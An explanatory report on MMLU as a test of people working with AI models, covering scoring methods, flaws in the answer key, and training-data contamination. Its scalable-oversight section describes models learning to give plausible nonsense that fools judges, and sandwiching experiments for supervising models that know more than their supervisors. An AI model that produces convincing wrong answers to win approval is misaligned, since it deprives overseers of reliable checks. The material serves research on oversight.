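# MMLU as a Test of People Working with AI Models

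## What MMLU contains and how assisted performance is measured

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a test of about 16,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other American universities released it in 2020 to measure how much language models know. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. For some years afterward, nearly every developer of a new model reported an MMLU score. Since 2022, researchers have also given the questions to people, letting some of them consult a model, to see how much the model helped. Whether MMLU is a good test of that help depends partly on its questions and partly on which scores researchers compare.

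### The questions

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* because earlier tests of language models had quickly become too easy. Leading models outscored people on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within about a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, at least as quickly. Yet the same models remained well below people at understanding language in general. The researchers suspected that existing tests missed most of what models were learning from Wikipedia, thousands of books and countless websites. They therefore chose subjects that people have to study. They left out the usual large training set because they assumed that a model would already have learned the material from such text.

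Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online material. They took practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use in admissions, and for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. They also took questions written for undergraduate courses and for readers of Oxford University Press books. Most of MMLU therefore consists of existing questions that examiners wrote for people. A few parts have other origins, such as the subject "moral scenarios", which includes questions from an earlier dataset by several of the researchers behind MMLU. It asks which of two short first-person stories describes something clearly wrong, and the answer key is based on common moral intuition rather than textbook facts.

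Of the 57 subjects, 19 are in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 13 are in the humanities and 12 are in the social sciences. The remaining 13 form a mixed group that includes clinical knowledge, accounting, nutrition and a subject named "miscellaneous". Among the subjects with a level in their names, one is elementary, 14 are high-school, six are college and four are professional. The other 32, such as astronomy and world religions, have no level in their names. A single MMLU average therefore combines elementary mathematics with questions meant for future lawyers and doctors.

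Hendrycks and colleagues divided the questions into three sets. The development set has five questions per subject, which serve as worked examples. The validation set, with 1,540 questions, is for adjusting settings, and the test set, with 14,079, is for the final score. (These figures add up to 15,904, four fewer than the reported 15,908.) Every subject has at least 100 test questions, more than most exams for people.

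One anatomy question is about where the hyoid, a small bone in the throat, comes from in the embryo. The options are pharyngeal arches, ridges of tissue in the embryo's neck: the first alone, the first and second, the second alone, or the second and third. The answer is D, the second and third. In a high-school statistics question, a student's exam score of 80 is at the 90th percentile, the examiner adds five points to everyone's score, and the candidate must give the student's new percentile. It is still the 90th, because nobody's rank has changed.

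This difference matters when a person can consult a model. Someone who has forgotten all their statistics can follow an explanation of the percentile question and see that it is right. No one can work out the origin of the hyoid by reasoning, so a person who asks a model about it must either trust the answer or look for signs of unreliability, such as a different answer on a second try. MMLU contains many questions of both kinds, and the overall score does not separate them.

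### How a model gets its score

Getting a letter answer from a language model is less simple than having a person mark one on a sheet, and the method can greatly change the score.

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Hendrycks and colleagues used these probabilities to determine the model's answers. Their program gave the model a line naming the subject, then the question with its lettered options, then the word "Answer:". It compared the probabilities of only four tokens, A, B, C and D, and took the most likely as the model's choice. The model can get the question right even if its most likely next token isn't one of these letters. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, by Hugging Face, which ran a popular ranking of open models, gives the example of a model whose most likely next word is "Zygote". The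 model still earns the point if the correct letter is more probable than the other three.

Worked examples reduce such mishaps. In a zero-shot test, the model sees only the question it must answer. In a five-shot test, it first sees the five development questions for that subject, with their answers. Five questions can teach little about a subject such as anatomy, but they show the model that a single letter should follow "Answer:". The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored about 37.7% without examples and 43.9% with them. The order of the examples can also affect the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave the small open model Qwen3-8B the same 1,000 MMLU questions and the same five examples in five different orders, and its score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Five orders and one model are too few to establish how large the effect usually is,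 but the result suggests that "five-shot" alone is an incomplete description of a test.

Alternatively, the model writes its answer and a program reads off the letter. Mai and Liang (2024) explain in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that HELM, Stanford's evaluation project, moved to this method because many companies' interfaces do not reveal token probabilities. With this method, a model can lose points for how it formats its answer. Claude 3, a family of models from the company Anthropic, replied in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with a single letter. *MMLU*, Inspect Evals' documentation for an open-source version of the test, reports a more extreme case. On samples of 200 questions or fewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 84% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored zero, because Gemini had begun to work through each problem in writing and the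 scorer marked that as wrong. Blind guessing would have earned about 25%, so the zero does not measure what Gemini knows.

The third option is to let the model answer freely, often after instructing it to reason step by step, and then extract its choice from the text with a fixed rule or a second model. According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), earlier work found that models perform better this way than when a program compares letter probabilities. Free answers are also closer to what a user sees. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, for models trained to follow instructions, the answer indicated by the first token often differed from the one the model went on to write. In an example from *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), a response begins "A possible answer could be C", which a program that reads only the first token would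 count as A. The score can also depend heavily on the extraction rule. On a mathematics test, Verma ran three plausible rules over one fixed set of responses and got scores from 54.59% to 90.37%.

Some programs have instead compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the wording. Hugging Face found that the open model LLaMA 65B scored 48.8% on MMLU with this method and 63.6% when the program compared only the letters.

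Verma's results suggest that most of the extreme scores come from a mismatch between the scoring method and the format of the model's responses. Three sound methods gave Qwen3-14B between 75.2% and 77.2% on 1,000 MMLU questions. A fourth gave it 21.1% because it looked for the answer letter at a point in the response where the model's chat format did not reliably put it. A researcher who reads a few dozen outputs will usually catch an error of that size, but smaller gaps are harder to notice. When Mai and Liang retested 25 models with standard prompts, some scores differed from the developers' own by as much as five points, which is about the size of effect that researchers may be trying to detect in experiments with people assisted by AI.

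### Four conditions and two comparisons

An experiment on assisted performance can involve four scores. The unaided score is the share of questions people answer correctly without a model or other outside help. The model-alone score is the share a model answers correctly on its own. The assisted score is the share people answer correctly when they can consult the model. The expert score is the share that specialists in each subject would answer correctly, and it shows how much room remains above the other scores.

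Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set the pattern for using these conditions with MMLU. They believed they were the first to put its questions to people. That overlooks the crowd workers whose score of 34.5% Hendrycks and colleagues had already reported, though the assisted condition does seem to have been new. Their choices show how much each label leaves open:

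- Unaided participants could not use the model or search the web.
- Assisted participants had a chat window beside the question. The software did not pass the question to the model, so participants decided what to ask, and they could clear the conversation and start again.
- The model alone took the test in three ways: by letter probabilities with no examples, by letter probabilities with five examples, and after writing out its reasoning 20 times, with a scoring model picking the best attempt.
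- No experts took part. The expert figure was the estimate of 89.8% by Hendrycks and colleagues, which rests partly on the results of top human candidates in the original exams and partly on educated guesses.

Two different questions can then be put to the scores. Augmentation means that the assisted score is higher than the unaided score. Complementarity means that it is higher than both the unaided score and the model-alone score. As differences:

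augmentation gain = assisted − unaided

complementarity gain = assisted − the larger of (unaided, model-alone)

Suppose people score 60% unaided, the model scores 80% alone, and people with the model score 75%. The augmentation gain is 15 points and the complementarity gain is minus 5. The model helped these people, but they would have scored 5 points higher by copying all its answers. Only an assisted score above 80% would show that people had improved on the model's answers.

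*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) draws the same distinction under the names "human augmentation" and "synergy". *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property that a team has when it makes fewer errors than either the person or the system alone. It adds that a team can settle on an option that neither member first proposed. On MMLU, a person and a model that both start with wrong answers may therefore still reach the right one by discussing the question.

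The two measures give different results in practice. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI in many kinds of task, pooled 1,955 results and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. Results varied widely between studies. A finding that AI helps people does not show whether the combination does better or worse than the better of the two alone.

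Any weakness in the model-alone score also affects the measurement of complementarity. Google advertised an MMLU score of 90.04% for its model Gemini Ultra, obtained with an elaborate prompting method. Mai and Liang note that the model scored 83.7% with ordinary five-shot prompting. If people working with Gemini Ultra had scored 87%, they would have shown complementarity against the lower score but not the higher. Both scores are accurate, but they measure the model under different conditions. Assisted participants converse with the model and can ask it to explain itself, so the fairest comparison is with the model when it is also free to write out its reasoning. If the model alone is limited to a single letter, its score understates what it could do for participants, and the difference is wrongly credited to them.

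### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching idea

The researchers who first gave people a model to help with MMLU were mainly studying scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors. Developers train models partly on human judgments of which responses are good, which works as long as the judges can tell. A judge who cannot tell sound medical advice from plausible nonsense will reward some of each, and the model will learn to produce both.

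The problem is hard to study in advance. In 2022 no system broadly exceeded human abilities, and if one had, nobody could have checked whether its supervisors were getting things right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model is more able than ordinary participants but less able than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts grade the result only once the participants are satisfied with it. Bowman and colleagues borrow Cotra's example, in which people with no medical training try to get a model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a doctor or a medical book. The participants are in the position everyone might be in with a more capable future system, except that experts can catch their mistakes.

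The full proposal is expensive because participants may retrain the model, the cycle of attempt and grading may run many times, and experts must be available at the end of each round. Bowman and colleagues simplified it in two ways. They let participants influence the model only through conversation, and they replaced the experts with MMLU's existing answer key. They expected MMLU's specialised questions to draw on knowledge that the model had and most participants lacked. They also expected the model to be poor at combining that knowledge, which would leave the person something to do. Assisted people scored higher than either unaided people or the model alone.

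Complementarity is the natural measure of success in this design. The model starts out ahead of the participants, so beating their own unaided score shows little, since they could do that by copying its answers. Complementarity is also hard to achieve. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which collaboration helped more when people began ahead of the AI, while human involvement often lowered performance when the AI began ahead, which is the situation sandwiching deliberately creates.

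MMLU comes with a free answer key, so researchers can grade every response immediately and by the same rule. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice for a related reason, because free text is hard to grade and has no standard measure of quality. With 57 subjects, the key also covers more subjects than any panel of specialists a laboratory could hire, and no specialist has to be available when a participant finishes.

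Using an answer key instead of experts has a drawback, which Bowman and colleagues acknowledge. Without experts taking part, nobody can measure how well an expert would have done with the same model, so expert performance, the upper slice of the sandwich, has to be estimated. The method also limits the experiment to questions with one agreed answer, while much of the advice people seek from a model has none. An expert who meets an unexpected answer can ask for the reasoning and may change their mind, but the key is fixed, so a participant who talks the model out of a mistake that the key shares will lose the point.

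## Audits of the questions and the answer key

How often participants lose points this way depends on how many mistakes the key contains. A blogger and a YouTube channel had pointed out individual errors by 2023, but nobody had counted them systematically. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) started with 3,000 questions from 30 subjects. The version published a year later (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025) extended the audit to 5,700 questions, with 100 chosen at random from each of the 57 subjects. The resulting dataset is called MMLU-Redux.

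### How the annotators judged a question

Fourteen annotators, all authors of the paper, checked the questions. They were too few to include a specialist in each of the 57 subjects, so they relied heavily on sources. They searched the web for each question and, if they found where it came from, compared the source's answer with MMLU's key before deciding which to accept. If they found no source, they looked for evidence in textbooks, on government websites and from bodies such as the World Health Organization. If they were still unsure, they marked the question as needing an expert.

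Every question went through the same decision tree. The annotator asked whether the question was clear, then whether the options were clear, then how many of the options were correct. If exactly one was correct, the annotator checked it against the key. The process stopped at the first failure, so there are five types of flaw:

| Flaw | Example | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which is missing | 2.47% |
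| Unclear options | "Atlantic" and "Ocean" are separate options for the largest ocean on Earth | 0.44% |
| No correct option | The options for the winner of football's 2020–21 Champions League leave out Chelsea | 0.62% |
| Several correct options | The key accepts the formula (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but not F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same | 1.54% |
| Wrong answer in the key | The key has "endemic", not "pandemic", for a virus that emerges suddenly and spreads globally | 1.42% |

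(The football example must be invented, since MMLU came out before that season ended.) The annotators stopped at the first problem they found in each question, so a confusingly worded question with a wrong key counts only as unclear. The 1.42% figure for wrong keys is therefore more likely too low than too high.

Gema and colleagues also checked how far the labels depended on the annotator. They compared the labels of three annotators in five error-prone subjects using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

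kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. Kappa for whether a question was flawed at all was 1.0 in formal logic, 0.95 in college chemistry, 0.71 in logical fallacies, 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. The lower values leave considerable disagreement. Suppose two annotators each call 17 of 100 human sexuality questions flawed, which is the number in MMLU-Redux. They would agree on about 72 questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.64 means they agree on about 90. They differ on the other ten, and both flag only about 12 of the same questions. The overall flaw rate in such a subject may be roughly right even though many individual labels are open to dispute.

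### How many questions are flawed, and why

The annotators found flaws in 57 of the 100 virology questions, the most of any subject, and 33 of those 57 had the wrong answer in the key. Logical fallacies had 26 flawed questions and college chemistry had 25, while nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, had none. Virology and college chemistry together account for 54 of the 107 wrong answers in the key across the whole sample.

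The 2024 version of the paper reported that more than 9% of the questions were flawed, but its 30 subjects included most of the worst ones. The subjects added later were mostly clean, and the rate across all 5,700 questions checked is 5.9%. That figure gives every subject equal weight, although MMLU has 1,534 test questions in professional law and only 100 in business ethics. The 2025 version still contains the 9% figure, but it also gives an estimate that weights each subject by its size. That estimate is 6.49%, or about 910 of the 14,042 test questions in the copy of MMLU that the annotators used. Nearly a third of those 910 are in professional law, where the 18% rate comes from a single sample of 100 questions. If the true rate in law were 11% or 25%, the estimate for the whole test would change by almost a percentage point.

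Many of the faults arose when the questions were copied, and MMLU's thin documentation makes them hard to trace. The virology questions mostly came from a textbook's online quizzes. One asks for the best way to prevent future outbreaks of Ebola. MMLU's key gives "Arrange rapid intervention into West Africa with EU and USA army teams", but the textbook's quiz gives a different answer. Some college chemistry questions ran over several lines in the source, and part of the question became option A. The real options each moved down one place and the last one was lost, but the key kept the old letter, which now belonged to a wrong answer. Other chemistry questions had five options in the source, and cutting them to four sometimes removed the correct one.

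Some questions were sound where they first appeared but lost their context in MMLU. The professional law and professional accounting questions rely on American rules without identifying them as American, and their answers can go out of date when the rules change. Many of the errors in the formal logic questions were already in the source, a publisher's website for students. In global facts, reputable sources sometimes contradict each other. For a question about how corrupt Ethiopians considered their political parties in 2013, Our World in Data supports MMLU's answer, but Transparency International's survey supports a different one.

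### What the flaws do to models' scores

In the 2024 version, Gema and colleagues compared ten models in five error-prone subjects, first on all the sampled questions and then on only the sound ones. In virology, the models scored between 53% and 56% on all the questions, which would have made them look poor at the subject, but between 84% and 93% on the sound ones.

The changes in ranking are less convincing. The paper's example is Palmyra X v3, a model from the company Writer, which rose from fourth to first in virology. Six models, including Palmyra, had tied on 56%, so its fourth place meant little. Only 43 of the virology questions were sound, so the difference between Palmyra's 93% and the next-best score of 91% is one question. Palmyra also has the same ten scores in the table as Google's PaLM 2, which looks like a copying error.

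The 2025 version has stranger values. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, moves from 16th to first in virology, but the first-place rank comes from a comparison of only ten models, so the two ranks must come from different lists. In human sexuality, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 91% on all the questions and 43% on the questions without errors. A single set of answers can't produce both scores, because removing 17 of the 100 questions would leave GPT-4 with at least 74 correct answers out of 83, or 89%. The 43% may come from a different run or from a failure to extract the model's answers. The model responses came from HELM, where a correct answer in the wrong format could score nothing. Flawed questions clearly lower scores in the worst-affected subjects, but these tables are weak evidence that flawed questions change which model is best.

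Gema and colleagues also compared how often models matched the key on flawed and sound questions. Models usually matched it less often on the flawed questions, but in professional law and formal logic some did as well or better, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of memorisation. This reasoning works for questions with a wrong key. A model that can answer them correctly will lose the point, so one that regularly matches wrong keys was probably trained on them, unless it makes the same mistakes as the key. But only three of the 31 flawed questions in the law and logic samples have a wrong key, while 20 have several correct options. When two options are correct, a model that was not trained on the test will still match the key about half the time.

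Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a clearer case on other tests. One reward model, a model trained to score other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, while similar models agreed with 38%. They could not tell whether the model had been trained on the labels or its developers had tuned it too closely to those tests.

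### Finding flawed questions automatically

MMLU-Redux leaves more than 8,000 test questions unchecked. Gema and colleagues tried using models to find flawed questions, with poor results. The best was Claude 3 Opus, which read relevant Wikipedia passages before judging each question. It caught 83% of the flawed questions but raised so many false alarms that it scored only 41.9 out of 100 on F2, a measure that penalises missed flaws more heavily than false alarms. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

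Later researchers have had more success by looking at which models get a question right. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, assumed that a model that does well on the rest of a test should also tend to do well on any one question. They measured how strongly success on each question was associated with success on the others, and flagged the questions with the weakest or most negative association. One such question asks what a parsimonious model is in statistics. The correct answer is a model that uses as few variables as possible to explain the data, but the key has "Includes too many variables". The question was flagged because strong AI models lose the point and weak ones sometimes gain it by guessing.

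Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine sets of questions, four of them from MMLU, and gave human reviewers the 50 most suspicious questions in each. The reviewers confirmed flaws in up to 84% of a set's 50 questions. They also found errors in high-school mathematics that an earlier revision had missed. In clinical knowledge, two licensed medical professionals found several kinds of fault, including a question whose keyed answer says that blood lactate falls during intense exercise. MMLU-Redux flags only one of its 100 questions in that subject. Its sample may happen to contain few flawed questions, but a question it doesn't flag may still be flawed.

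Land and Bikel fitted a curve to each question, a technique known as item response theory. The curve gives the probability P that a model of ability θ matches the key:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, b is the question's difficulty and a sets how steep the curve is. The weakest models have a probability of matching the key near c, roughly what guessing would give, and the strongest have a probability near d. So d should be close to 1 if the key is right, and close to 0 if it is wrong, because the strongest models should then almost never match it. The researchers fitted every question both ways and flagged those for which d = 0 gave the better fit. They used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven tests, none of them MMLU. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were judged to have a wrong label. The judge was mainly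 another model, GPT-5.4, so the figure measures agreement with a strong model rather than with human experts.

These methods are good at finding some wrong keys quickly, but there is little evidence on how many they miss. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, made one of the few direct comparisons with MMLU-Redux. They replaced each question's wrong options with city names, which should make the answer obvious, and flagged questions that several models still got wrong. Of the 373 questions they could compare, only nine were flawed according to MMLU-Redux. Their method flagged two of those nine and no others. When they added a model's judgement of each question's clarity, they caught four of the nine, with seven false alarms. Nine flawed questions are too few to reliably estimate the share that the method misses.

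Methods that compare models' answers with the key cannot find some errors. If every model has memorised the key's wrong answer, the question looks easy and sound. For this reason, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) treats its error counts as a minimum. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) cleans MMLU by taking the questions that two models both got wrong and asking a GPT model to answer them. If both models have learned a wrong key, their answers are marked correct and the question is never sent to the GPT model.

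The number of flaws also depends on what counts as one. For a high-school mathematics question on factoring 36 − 9x², the keyed answer is 9(2 − x)(2 + x). The reviewer working with Truong and colleagues called the key wrong because two other options also multiply out to the original expression. Many teachers would defend the key, since only that answer is fully factored. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit in which a model judges questions by standards from education, finds at least two writing flaws in 64% of MMLU questions. This is compatible with the estimated error rate of 6.49%, because a clumsily written question can still have one correct answer and the right key.

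### How a wrong key distorts an assisted score

Suppose two participants get the question about parsimonious models and consult an AI model that has memorised MMLU's key. It gives them both the key's wrong answer, that a parsimonious model includes too many variables. One participant copies the answer and gets the point. The other remembers that "parsimonious" means sparing, challenges the AI model and chooses the correct option. This participant gets no point for doing what an experiment on human oversight is meant to detect.

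The effect can be large in Virology, where the annotators found 33 wrong keys in 100 questions. If we assume for simplicity that the other 67 questions are sound, a model that has memorised ten of the wrong keys and answers everything else correctly is right on 90 questions. It scores 77%, from the 67 sound questions and the ten memorised errors. A participant who copies all the model's answers also scores 77%. A participant who corrects the ten errors and copies the rest is right on every question but scores 67%, so the experiment would record a complementarity gain of minus 10 points.

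Measured augmentation is biased in the opposite direction. An expert working without the model would also score 67% on these questions, but could reach 77% by copying the model's ten errors. This would count as a 10-point gain from using the model, even though the expert's answers had become less accurate.

These numbers are extreme compared with the test as a whole, where an estimated 1.42% of questions have wrong keys. A participant who answers 50 questions drawn at random will see fewer than one of these on average. Even if the model had memorised every wrong key and participants corrected them all, their average score would fall by only about 1.4 points. That distortion is small if people gain 15 points from using a model, but serious if the experiment tests whether they beat the model by two points. It could be much larger in an experiment that draws heavily on virology or college chemistry.

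The other flaws can make a participant lose a point for a sound answer. If two options are correct, a participant may reason carefully, switch from the model's choice to the other correct option, and lose the point. A participant in London who asks the model about a contract may get an answer that is sound under English law but wrong under the American key. Such questions also lower the ceiling, the highest score a perfectly informed person can expect.

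### Using only the sound questions

Researchers can avoid flawed questions by using only those that have passed an audit. Removing the 338 flawed questions from MMLU-Redux leaves 5,362, or 38% of MMLU's test set. That is a considerable loss for testing models, but it matters less in experiments with people, which can rarely ask each participant more than a few dozen questions. ChatBench, an experiment in which people discussed test questions with a model, used questions from MMLU-Redux, and the developers of the Qwen3 models also report results on it. The original test remains in use. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) chose it to measure general knowledge because it was the most popular test of that kind.

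Cleaning the test changes what the score means. Professional law makes up 11% of the original test questions but less than 2% of the sound ones in MMLU-Redux, because the annotators took 100 questions from every subject. A score on the cleaned set is not directly comparable with a published MMLU score, so researchers need to test the model alone on the same questions they give to people. Cleaning also leaves coverage uneven, with 43 questions in virology and 100 in philosophy. Researchers could keep some of the wrongly keyed questions by correcting the key to the answers the annotators suggested, but MMLU-Redux leaves the original keys in place.

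An experiment with only clean questions also cannot show whether participants notice when a question is ambiguous or leaves out something important. People often ask models such questions outside an exam, and noticing the problem is part of using a model well. Including MMLU's flawed questions would not test this either, because the answer sheet has no option for "this question cannot be answered".

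## Published scores of models and of unaided people

Even with clean questions, a score for people working with a model means little unless it is compared with the scores of the model alone and of people alone. Developers have published MMLU scores for many models. Scores for unaided people are much rarer, and the two best known, 34.5% for crowd workers and 89.8% for experts, both come from the 2020 paper that introduced the test.

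### From 43.9% to a plateau

In 2020 most language models did no better on MMLU than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3. The three smaller ones scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, and the largest scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a model trained specifically to answer questions, scored 48.9% with about a sixteenth as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). GPT-3's scores were uneven across subjects, with 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects depended heavily on mathematics or calculation. It did better in college medicine (47.4%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%), although people usually learn elementary mathematics first.

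Hendrycks and colleagues were unsure whether larger models of the same kind would ever solve the test. Forecasters had predicted a best score of 63.4% for June 2023, but DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.6% in the spring of 2022. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4.

After GPT-4, scores almost stopped rising. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) puts the leading models of early and mid-2024 between 86% and 88% on MMLU, with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 88.0%. GPT-4o scored only 1.6 points more than GPT-4, which had scored 42.5 points more than GPT-3. The test is saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Flawed questions, an estimated 6.49% of the total, account for part of this, and easy questions account for more. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of MMLU's questions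 from 0 to 9, it rated nearly a third below 4. The two-point spread among the leading models is also smaller than the five points by which a change of prompt can move a single model's score.

Small models can still improve on MMLU. In the same comparison, open models with fewer than four billion parameters scored between 37.9% and 70.9%, which explains why developers of small models still use the test. In 2026, Sassella and colleagues tested an Italian model with 16 billion parameters. It scored higher on MMLU than two models of similar size and design and lower than OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They also listed the tests in the papers that introduced four well-known families of open models. Three of those papers, on Llama 3, gpt-oss and DeepSeekMoE, reported the original MMLU.

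Independent testers no longer rely on MMLU to compare the strongest models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, bases its main index on nine tests, none of which is a version of MMLU. It still runs Global-MMLU-Lite, a short multilingual version, outside the index.

### MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU-Pro, released in 2024, was meant to restore the difficulty that MMLU had lost. It has up to ten options per question instead of four, so blind guessing scores about 10% rather than 25%, and its questions rely more on reasoning and less on recall. It did not last long as a test of the best models, and Artificial Analysis now lists it among "legacy evaluations" in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's account of its methods.

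The same list includes Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions from the research organisation Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it in the index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning. The model writes its own answer instead of choosing from options, and a second model checks whether it matches the key. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%.

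The breakdown of these scores reverses the pattern of 2020, when GPT-3 was especially weak at calculation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge questions. Such an exam is designed to test obscure facts, so the lower scores don't mean that models know little. They do matter for anyone who plans to give the questions to people working with a model, because the best models are now most often wrong about obscure facts, which a participant cannot check by reasoning.

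### Test questions in training data

Some of the rise in MMLU scores may come from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. MMLU is very vulnerable to contamination because its questions came from free websites and have also been available in a public file since 2020. A developer who deletes every copy of the file from its training data may still train on the original quiz pages.

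Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-3 had memorised questions. They reasoned that it would find the wording of memorised questions highly predictable and would also answer them correctly, so the subjects with the most predictable questions should have the best scores. The correlation was negative, at −0.43 without worked examples and −0.56 with them. But the check compared averages for whole subjects, so GPT-3 may still have memorised some individual questions, and the check did not cover later models.

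Researchers can search training text that is public. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool for finding exact strings of words in very large collections of text. The tool found 27.7% of MMLU's entries and 16.2% of MMLU-Pro's in DCLM-baseline, an open collection with text up to 2022. OpenAI checked 1,000 randomly chosen examples and estimated the overlap between MMLU and GPT-4's training text at about 0.6%. The two MMLU figures may both be right because they concern different training text, but only OpenAI can search GPT-4's.

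Finding a question in the training data does not show that the model gained from it. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes web pages that contain a question and its answer from pages that contain only the question. It found that contamination had little effect on MMLU scores. OpenAI's figures for a medical self-assessment exam are consistent with this. Of the exam's 1,080 multiple-choice questions, 18.5% overlapped with GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 scored 73.0% on those and 75.1% on the rest. Training once on a web page, among billions of others, may have little effect on a model's answers.

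*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained heavily on reworded MMLU questions reached GPT-4's level on the test. A search for exact wording would not find this kind of contamination, and a developer could cause it unintentionally by buying or generating practice questions that closely follow the originals.

When a model's training data is secret, researchers need a way to test whether it included the benchmark's questions without seeing the data. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked the model to supply it. One question is how rubella causes abnormalities in a foetus. A knowledgeable model could work out the correct answer, that the virus crosses the placenta early in pregnancy,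 but it could not easily guess the hidden option, because an examiner could have written countless wrong answers. ChatGPT reproduced the hidden option exactly in 52% of cases and GPT-4 in 57%. (The paper's introduction gives 57% for ChatGPT.) When the researchers trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, its rate rose to nearly 100%.

Some wrong options are easy to guess, so these percentages are not the share of MMLU that the models had memorised. In the question about the hyoid bone, anyone who sees "the first alone", "the first and second" and "the second and third" can supply "the second alone". Deng and colleagues filtered out questions whose options were strongly related, which should have removed many such cases but perhaps not all. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied the same method to three models and found that they guessed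 hidden options much more often on existing tests, including the machine-learning questions in MMLU-Pro, than on newly generated questions. The new questions may also have less predictable wrong options, so this comparison is only suggestive evidence of memorisation.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran the largest set of such checks on MMLU. They took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and searched the web for each. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained at least 30% of its eight-word sequences and the text of the correct answer. By this criterion, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. They estimated that contamination adds about four points to scores by multiplying a reported accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, not by measuring the effect.

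Their second experiment put 100 other questions to six models in the original wording and in two rewritten forms. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% when GPT-4o reworded the questions, and to 54.5% when it also replaced names with indirect descriptions. But GPT-4o scored only 58.8% on the original questions, far below its usual 88%, and rose to 67.7% on the reworded ones. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored 29.2%, hardly better than guessing. A fault in reading the models' answers could explain scores this low, but the choice of subjects plausibly could not. Reddy M and Karmakar also argue that accuracy fell most in the most contaminated subjects, law and ethics, but neither of the two subjects they used, professional law and moral scenarios, is among the 15 they list as most contaminated.

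In the third experiment, the method of Deng and colleagues flagged 72.5% of questions as memorised. A question counted if the model reproduced half of a hidden option or filled in one missing word of the question. Language models learn to fill in missing words, so a model can do this without having seen the question before. The average was 14.2% on the stricter measure, which required an exact copy of the hidden option.

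### New questions in the style of MMLU

The best way to find out how much memory contributes to models' scores is to test them on new questions of equal difficulty. Zhao and colleagues at Microsoft came close to this with MMLU-CF. They began with 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 websites, chose 50,000 by difficulty and subject, had three models check those for errors, and kept 20,000. Half are public and half are secret. Before release, 96% of the differences between a model's scores on the two halves were under one point, so if models later start to do better on the public half, it has probably leaked into their training data.

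GPT-4o's score fell from 88.0% on MMLU to 73.4% on MMLU-CF, and it is tempting to treat the missing 14.6 points as the effect of contamination. The researchers' own breakdown shows that this would be a mistake:

| Questions | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% |
| New questions in their original wording | 79.8% |
| The same, reworded | 78.6% |
| The same, reworded and with the options in a new order | 77.9% |
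| The same, with "None of the other choices" replacing an option in about half the questions | 73.4% |

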